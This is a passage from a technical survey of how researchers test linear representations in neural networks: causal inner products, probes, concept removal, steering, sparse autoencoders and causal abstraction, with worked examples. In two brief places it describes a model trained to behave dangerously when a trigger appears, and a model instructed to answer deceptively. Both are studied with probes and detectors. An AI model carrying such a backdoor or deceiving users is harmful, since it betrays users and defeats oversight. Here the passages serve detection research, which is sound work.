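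Cain recommends either using measures that do not depend on the coordinates or putting the vectors in standard coordinates. One way to do the latter is whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In the digits network, the variances along the main axes ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, and all were close to 1 afterwards.

### The causal inner product

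Whitening makes cosines reproducible, but it does not explain why they should reflect meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an argument for why they should. A language model turns a text x into a context vector λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Training depends only on these probabilities, and many different sets of vectors produce the same probabilities, so training does not determine the cosines.

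Park and colleagues define a concept by word pairs that differ only in that concept, called counterfactual pairs. For gender, these include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". If the difference between the two words' output vectors points the same way for every pair, that direction represents the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen" and the French words "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because both change the word's language.

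A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. It replaces u · v with uᵀMv for a suitable matrix M. Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors, counting each word in the vocabulary once. Using this M is the same as whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary cosine.

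A vocabulary of four words is enough to show how this works.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for language is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Across the four words, the first entry has variance 0.5, the second has variance 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25. Inverting this covariance matrix gives

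uᵀMv = 4u₁v₁ − 4u₁v₂ − 4u₂v₁ + 8u₂v₂.

For gender and language this is 4 − 4 = 0, so the two are orthogonal. Tripling an axis would also change the covariance matrix, and the result would still be 0.

The estimate assumes that knowing one concept's value for a word chosen at random from the vocabulary tells us almost nothing about a separable concept's value. If "reine" were missing, every French word would be male, and the same calculation would give gender and language a cosine of 0.5. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no output vector for the whole word.

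Even if the assumption holds, it determines only which cosines are zero. It doesn't fix the relative lengths of the separable directions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. If we made the language direction three times as long, it would still be orthogonal to gender, but the cosine between gender and the combined change from "king" to "reine" would fall from 0.71 to 0.32.

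Causally separable concepts can still be causally related in the world. A writer can describe a dry road in the rain or a wet road under a clear sky, so rain and wetness are separable by this definition, even though rain causes wetness. A cosine of 0 between them would be correct, but it would not show whether either causes the other.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The causal inner product also connects two ways of using a direction. In the model's formula, the log odds of "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of the context vector and the difference between the two words' output vectors. The gender direction (1, 0) therefore works as a probe, and its dot product with the context vector gives the log odds that the next word is female.

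Changing gender alone requires a different vector. Adding (1, 0) to the context vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Multiplying the probe direction by M gives (4, −4), which points in the same direction as (1, −1). Park and colleagues prove in general that a causal inner product turns the direction for reading a concept into the direction for steering it.

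They tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and vectors with 4,096 entries. They used 27 concepts, such as gender, plural, past tense and English-to-French, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair aligned with it. Pairs for the same concept aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as a bus and its seats.

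Most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. The French-to-Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. Adding the steering vector for gender to the context "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

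### Why the ordinary cosine sometimes works

The ordinary cosine worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, where most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal even without whitening. There were exceptions, such as the direction from common to rare words, which overlapped with many concepts it should have been separate from. On Gemma-2B, the ordinary cosine did not reflect meaning at all, according to Park and colleagues, but the causal inner product still made separable concepts nearly orthogonal.

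Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute the partial success of cosine similarity to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. They prove that, in a simplified version of next-word prediction, gradient descent pulls all the differences for a concept towards a single direction and aligns the output vectors with the context vectors.

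They also trained models on simulated data with three to seven binary concepts. The differences between output vectors for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.997. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not they depended on each other, which counts against using orthogonality as evidence of independence. However, most of the dependencies in the simulation were weak. Every probability was drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7, so when a concept had a single cause, changing that cause shifted the concept's probability by only 0.13 on average. Stronger dependencies might have made the directions less orthogonal.

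### The objection from nonsense concepts

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) questioned whether near-orthogonality is evidence of anything. They examined a follow-up by Park's group, which applies the same whitening to hierarchies such as animals and mammals. Using the group's code, they tested categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories had the same orthogonal structure as the animals. They also found that joy and sadness looked orthogonal, although they expected opposites to have a negative cosine.

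Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), finding the same structure in random, untrained output vectors. They give two reasons for this. The first is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two such directions varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.016. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses this property to prove that a layer can store exponentially many features.

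The second reason is that whitening pushes the vectors of different words towards orthogonality. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would then have the predicted structure. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with six letters that they divide into "bleggs" and "rubes".

However, such complete whitening would also destroy the alignment between word pairs for the same concept. If all word vectors were orthogonal, the difference between "king" and "queen" would be orthogonal to the difference between "man" and "woman". LLaMA-2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and its pairs for the same concept do align. The objection therefore removes most of the near-zero cosines' value as evidence, but it does not explain this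 alignment.

One of the follow-up's authors replied in a comment on Golechha and Nandi's post that they had plotted joy and sadness without estimating one of the directions involved, so the plot gave no information about it. The author agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones for a central prediction, that the difference between "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to "animal".

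One baseline replaces the parent category, "animal", with a random one, and gives a cosine far from 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result is nearly trivial. If c and r are unrelated vectors of equal length, then (c − r) · r is about −‖r‖², so the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71. Almost any two unrelated categories would therefore fail the test.

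The other baseline, which is more convincing, assigns the output vectors to words at random. This destroys their meaning but keeps the dimension and the whitening the same. The shuffled vectors still showed the predicted orthogonality at first, because the words for mammals were still a subset of the words for animals. Estimating each category from a separate random selection of its words removed the orthogonality for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones. This is good evidence that the geometry of hierarchies reflects meaning, although it does not test separable concepts such as gender and language.

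Even so, the meaning may come from correlations in text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical structure is real, but derives it from how often words appear near each other. It also finds that the structure does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

### How researchers use the measure now

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to directions for all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three language models. Most directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce this in high dimensions, so they interpret only the exceptions, and report that these follow known similarities between languages.

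Some overlap between directions also comes from how they are calculated. The directions from English to French and from French to German both use the French words. If the vectors for the three languages were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the two directions would be −0.5 even if the languages had nothing in common. Comparisons between directions that share a language should therefore use −0.5 as the baseline rather than 0.

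Researchers also often apply the theory to parts of a network it does not cover. Lee and colleagues stress that it applies only to the final layer, where the context vector is combined with the output vectors, so it does not justify claims about earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method for hierarchies cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and develops an alternative for intermediate layers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats the geometry as a choice and tries both the ordinary norm and one based on the covariance of the word vectors.

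### Baselines that make a cosine informative

The simplest baseline is the cosine between random directions, adjusted for the number of comparisons. With 27 concepts there are 351 pairs, and the largest absolute cosine among that many random pairs in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.05. A cosine of 0.2 would be far above that.

This calculation assumes that the vectors vary equally in every direction, as they do after whitening. If one of the 4,096 axes accounts for half of the variance, the typical cosine between two random vectors is 0.34 instead of 0.016. For unwhitened vectors, drawing the random directions from the network's own activations is safer. Shuffled words and nonsense categories provide a stricter baseline because they go through the same estimation procedure as the real concepts.

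A low cosine between two estimated directions should also be compared with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, because noise in the estimates pulls cosines towards 0. Suppose that the difference for a single word pair has a cosine of 0.3 with the concept's true direction, and that the rest is noise that differs from pair to pair. Averaging 63 pairs raises that cosine to 0.93, but averaging 4 pairs raises it to only 0.53. Two estimates of the same direction, each from 4 separate pairs, would have a cosine of about 0.28 with each other.

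Two concepts can look separable because their directions were estimated badly. To check for this, a researcher can split the word pairs for one concept in half, estimate a direction from each half and compute the cosine between the two directions. If that cosine is only 0.3, a cosine of 0.05 with another concept's direction is weak evidence that the concepts are separate.

Correlation in the data can cause the opposite error. Suppose a network represents rain along (1, 0) and wetness along (0, 1), and rain and wetness have a correlation of 0.8 in the data. A common way to estimate a concept's direction is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. Rainy days also tend to be wet, so if each variable is present half the time and they have equal effects on the activations, this method gives (1, 0.8) for rain and (0.8, 1) for wetness. The cosine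 of these estimates is 0.98, although the true directions are orthogonal. Counterfactual pairs avoid this error, since pairs of pictures that differ only in rain would give (1, 0).

### Matching features to true directions

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating activations from directions they choose themselves. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the activations and compare its features with the true directions. A common score is the mean maximum cosine similarity. To calculate it, researchers take the cosine similarity between each true direction and its most similar feature, then average these values. The coordinates are not a problem here because the researcher has fixed them.

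Like MCC, this score uses the best match, so larger dictionaries tend to score higher. In a space with 20 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random features typically has a cosine of about 0.65 with any given direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random features reaches only about 0.06. A score of 0.7 would therefore be weak evidence of a match in a small simulation but strong evidence in a large one.

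As with MCC, a feature can score 0.99 and still be slightly mixed. A feature halfway between two orthogonal directions has a cosine of 0.71 with both, and it counts as the best match for both if the dictionary contains nothing closer. *Feature Hedging* found that sparse autoencoders with too few features tend to merge correlated features. Requiring each feature to match only one direction would reveal that a direction is missing.

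Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model. Researchers can instead compare the features of two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts, but high cosine similarity then shows only that training gives a stable result, since both autoencoders may have merged the same two concepts.

Even if a feature points in exactly the true direction for a variable, its code may not follow that variable. Suppose that an activation is G · (1, 0) + L · (1, 1), where G and L are the amounts of two concepts. The feature (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the true direction for G. But if the code is the dot product of the activation and this feature, it equals G + L, so it is entangled. Taking the dot product with (1, −1) instead gives exactly G, although the cosine between (1, −1) and the true direction is only 0.71.

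## Whether the network uses what can be read from it

The checks described so far compare codes with causal variables or with each other. They would not show that the roadside sign depends on C, the code for wetness, rather than R, the code for rain. Finding that out requires changing the codes inside the network.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers usually begin with a probe. They run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations h at one layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that

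prediction = g(W h + b)

matches the labels as often as possible. The function g turns the scores into probabilities. The network itself does not change. A linear probe uses only this weighted sum, while more flexible probes add hidden layers.

A probe's high accuracy means that the concept can be read from the activations, not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, adds that the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies the concept, and that a flexible probe may have learned the labels itself while relying little on the network.

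Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test to detect probes that learn the labels themselves. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

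| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. The control also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on real tags than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were also about 6 points more accurate on random tags. The first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

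Even a highly selective probe provides no evidence that the network uses the tag, but some applications don't need that evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a language model that researchers had trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The detector scored inputs along a single direction, the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. An input with the trigger scored higher than one without it in more than 99% of pairs. The detector only has to raise an alarm, so it is useful even if the model's output doesn't depend on this direction.

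### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information by removing it. If a probe reads a concept along the direction w, subtracting the activation's component along w gives

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and the probe then gives every input the same score. Another probe might still find the concept elsewhere in the activations. They therefore trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Its accuracy without any removal was 94%.

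| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

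Probes easily found phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was masked, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions.

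Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship, but the mismatches between accuracy and importance for individual properties are clear enough.

The large effects at the top of the table are harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations, the procedure took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, which would damage almost any ability. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three. They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activation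 for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to remove all information about the labels that a linear probe could use.

| Property | Drop in word accuracy, original experiment | Drop, mean projection | Drop, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 87.1 points | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 81.8 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 32.2 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

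Removing equally many random directions now lowers performance by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but most of the original drop came from the loss of other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries. The phrase-boundary result is less vulnerable to this criticism, because removing too much information would create a false effect rather than hide a real one.

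Removing a code for a concept may have no effect even if the network uses the concept. Suppose the roadside network has two codes for wetness, and the sign lights up if either equals 1. Setting one to 0 changes nothing, although the sign depends entirely on wetness. Repeated removal also takes out linear copies in the same layer, but it may leave copies that only a nonlinear probe could read.

Controls can show more specifically what a positive result depends on. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They removed the direction that separates its representations of text from those of images, then gave it text-only problems. Accuracy on navigation problems fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. Removing any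 of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. Neither did removing directions chosen to remove the same amount of the activation, which rules out the size of the change as an explanation. In LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, removing the same direction lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues also examined two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but the researchers found no direction or small group of directions there whose removal selectively harmed spatial reasoning. Removing a single direction in the generation pathway did selectively harm spatial reasoning.

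### Replacement and steering

Researchers can remove the component along a direction, replace it with its value from another input, or add a fixed amount to it. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the concept direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along this direction is 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2.

| Intervention | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: set the reading to 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
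| Replacement: copy the reading from another input, here −1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |
| Steering: add 3 times the direction | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

In each case they run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

To test replacement, a researcher might take the reading from a picture of a wet road and insert it while the network processes a picture of a dry one. If the sign lights up, the inserted component carries something that is enough to change the output. Replacement uses a value that the network actually produces, but removal does not always do so. If the readings normally lie between 8 and 12, setting the reading to 0 may disrupt the network simply because that value is so unusual.

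*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares interventions by how completely they change a concept and how little they change anything else. Every method it tested showed a tradeoff between the two. Changing a concept to a different value was generally more complete and more reliable than removing it.

Steering adds the same vector for every input, and researchers measure how the output changes as they increase the vector's strength. Steering too strongly can break the output in a way that looks like success. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a language model that had been given conflicting instructions, such as to write in JSON and to write in plain text. In one setting, an automatic check gave a score of 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

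### Why an effect does not identify the mechanism

Suppose the sign lights up if C = 1 or H = 1, where H is a code for headlights. On a dry, bright afternoon, both codes are 0 and setting C to 1 lights the sign, so C is sufficient to change the output. On a rainy evening, both codes are 1 and setting C to 0 leaves the sign lit, so C is not necessary that evening. C is also not the only code that can light the sign, since setting H to 1 would light it too.

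Joshi, Mueller and colleagues find the same gap in research on language models. A typical replacement experiment shows that changing a set of components shifts the output on average. Researchers then call that set "the" mechanism, which implies that the behaviour would disappear without those components and that no others could produce it. Whether it would have disappeared is a counterfactual question about particular inputs, and the answer depends on what else stays fixed. A practical first step is to insert the components into runs without the behaviour and disrupt them in runs that have it. Disrupting C on a rainy evening, for example, would show that something else can light the sign.

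Successful steering leaves even more explanations possible. If an output equals 2C + H, a vector can raise it by 2 by adding 1 to C, adding 2 to H, or adding 0.5 to C and 1 to H. A vector that reliably steers the output may therefore leave C unchanged or change both C and H. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call such a vector a control handle. To claim that it corresponds to a variable the network computes with, a researcher would also need to show, for example, that it works under new conditions and changes only the intended concept.

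### The best probe is rarely the best steering vector

Reading a concept and changing it can require different directions, as the example of gender and language showed. Noise can also cause this difference. Suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to an activation, and unrelated noise has variance 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first entry a ninth of the weight it gives the second, so its direction is (1/9, 1). If the output depends on the sum of the two entries, a step of length 1 along this direction raises that sum by 1.10, while a step of the same length along (1, 1) raises it by 1.41.

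Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three language models. They compared directions ranging from a noise-adjusted probe to the plain difference between averages, holding the side effects of steering constant. The best direction for steering differed from the best one for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and steering consistently worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the direction that separated the activations best reached a steering score of 0.156, while the average of four separately trained probes reached 0.530.

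A probe can be designed from the start around what affects the network's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most effect on later computation. This improved steering by a median that ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while median concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely partly on directions that help them read a concept but have little effect on the output.

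### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a single probe that the network uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A probe direction w at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

They did not use ordinary logistic regression to find w, because equally good logistic regression probes can rely on different features. All the probes they trained this way were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but when they penalised large weights more strongly, only about 4 of the 30 most important features stayed the same.

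A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features rewrote each activation as a sum of terms f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how active it is. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Rank the features by how closely their directions align with the probe, |w · d_i|.
2. Rank them again by how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".
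3. Form a shared group from features near the top of both rankings, a probe-only group from features near the top of the first ranking alone, and a random group of the same size.
4. Subtract each group's terms from the activation, then record how often the answer flips and how far the probe's reading shifts.

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give about 2. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24% of its value, while removing the shared ones shifted it by only 5%.

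Probe-only features thus mainly affected the probe's reading, but they had some effect beyond it. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the flip rates were 12% for shared features, 9% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The difference between the first two groups was much smaller in this test.

A second comparison used sets of exactly 16 features.

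| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The fourth set flipped the most answers and also shifted the probe's reading the most, so flipping more answers does not generally mean shifting the reading less. The method that selected this set considered both alignment and activity. A feature contributes its activity times its alignment, f_i (w · d_i), to the probe's reading, so one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 10 contributes 2, while one with an alignment of 0.9 contributes nothing if it is never active. Removing the whole direction w flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found a direction that affects the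 answers. But its weights alone were a poor guide to which features along that direction were responsible, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge.

The direction of the flips, which they also take as a sign of causal control, is much less striking once the model's original answers are taken into account. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, but the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so the flip rates were 12% and 4%. The share of correct answers also fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model honest. The results come from one model, one layer and one task.

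### Separate codes with overlapping effects

A feature that changes its own concept may also change others, which tests of one concept at a time cannot detect. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore used sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar with random choices. They could set the correlation between two concepts by repeating sentences in which certain values occurred together, such as science and positive sentiment.

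Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders had high DCI disentanglement scores, meaning most features predicted only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over several features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. From these scores, they predicted that steering a feature might not change its own concept but would rarely change another.

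To test this, they found the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the final layer then measured how the log odds of every concept value changed. Let S_ij be the size of the change in concept value j when they steer the feature for i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = S_ii / Σ_j S_ij

independence of concept i = S_ii / Σ_j S_ji,

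where the sums leave out i itself and the other values of the same concept. Selectivity is low if the feature for science also changes tense or sentiment. Independence is low if the features for other concepts change science. A score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones combined, and scores can exceed 1.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
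|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

These averages contradict the prediction, although some individual features did much better. For a sentiment feature, the sum covers eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.29 means the average side effect is about 43% as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, the best average in the table, the side effect is about 15% as large. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently lower the scores. There is a proof that the sparse shift autoencoder can recover concepts separately, but it does not cover how later layers use those concepts.

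Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features interfere with each other. They steered two features separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. R² between the predicted and the actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in the table. Effects can add up this well even if neither feature is selective, as in this invented example of changes in log odds:

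| Steered feature | Science | Positive sentiment | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science feature | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Positive-sentiment feature | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Both | +3 | +4 | +3 |

The bottom row is exactly the sum of the other two rows, yet each feature's side effects are as large as its intended effect. Additivity requires only that the later layers respond roughly linearly, while selectivity also requires each feature to affect a single concept. Showing that two features do not interact therefore does not show that they control separate concepts.

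The experiment measures effects with probes on the final layer rather than in generated text, which is a weakness. The activations were also far outside their usual range. Mueller and colleagues chose features by how well they detect a concept, but they cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that such features hardly overlap with those that control the concept in the output. However, they also repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output.

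Some side effects of changing a representation may be correct. If a model has learned that rain wets roads, strengthening its representation of rain should also raise the probability it gives to a wet road. None of the four concepts caused another in the grammar, but both language models had learned from ordinary text, where subject and tone are often correlated.

### How papers word their results

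Joshi, Mueller and colleagues graded 186 claims by Pearl's levels. In 41% of them, the wording was one level above what the method could support, typically when papers used an intervention to support a claim about "the circuit". In another 12%, the wording was two levels too high, as when papers took a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model "encodes" something. Overstatement was about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain it.

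The total of 53.5% is less certain than it looks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight. When seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, graded the claims again with a fixed prompt, their totals ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 42%. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 the researchers had set in advance. They counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". The total falls to 47% if claims that exceeded the evidence only through a definite article or a conventional verb are left out.

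Their own use of "encodes" is also inconsistent. Their grading rules treat it as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A paper that used the verb to report a probe's accuracy would satisfy the checklist but count as overstated by two levels under the grading rules.

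## Testing a representation against a causal model

Removing a code or steering along it can show that a network's output depends on the code. A stricter test is to predict exactly what the output will become. If a code represents a variable in a stated causal model, setting the code should change the network's output in the same way that setting the variable changes the model's output. This is the most demanding of the proposed conditions because it requires a model of the whole computation as well as a list of variables.

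### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of such tests, which compare two causal models. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The high-level model is an algorithm with a few variables that a person can understand. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a function that turns the group's values into a value of the variable. The comparison ignores any activations that belong to no group.

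Let τ be the resulting map from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

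Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c, and someone proposes that it uses this algorithm:

- S := a + b
- T := S + c

Networks A and B each have two hidden activations, h1 and h2, and output their sum. In network A, h1 = a + b and h2 = c. In network B, h1 = a and h2 = b + c. Both networks get every total right, so their outputs alone cannot show which one computes the partial sum S.

An interchange intervention can test a representation against a causal model. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies some activations from the source run into the base run, and then computes the rest of the base run with those activations in place. For example, the base input could be (2, 3, 4), which totals 9, and the source input (7, 1, 5), which totals 13.

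1. In the algorithm, S is 5 for the base and 8 for the source. Setting S to 8 in the base run gives a total of 8 + 4 = 12.
2. In network A, h1 is 8 for the source. Copying it into the base run gives 8 + 4 = 12, as predicted.
3. In network B, h1 is 7 for the source. Copying it gives 7 + 7 = 14, so h1 does not play the role of S.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for network A but 10% for network B if the digits are random, because network B's output matches the algorithm's only when the base and the source have the same b. If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is 100% for both networks.

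The copied activation counts as S = 8 because the first two digits of the source add up to 8. Geiger and colleagues point out that this labelling can be inconsistent. If another input produced the same activation but its first two digits added up to 9, the activation could not be translated consistently into a value of S, and the abstraction would fail for that alignment.

Interchange accuracy is an average over inputs, so it depends on which inputs are used. Suppose the proposed algorithm is that the roadside sign follows rain, and that C is the code for rain. Copying C from one day's picture into another makes the sign show whether the source day's road was wet, whereas the algorithm predicts that the sign will show whether it rained that day. On the original 100 days these agree 95% of the time, as often as C matched rain. They differ only when the source is one of the five days with a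 truck. The code R, which has no effect on the sign, would still score 56%, because most days are dry and the sign is usually off. Scores should therefore be compared with a baseline, and the sources should include cases where the candidate variables differ.

### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so researchers apply an invertible function φ to a whole layer, swap some entries of the result between runs, and apply the inverse of φ before the network continues. Distributed alignment search learns φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. It normally restricts φ to rotations and similar linear maps.

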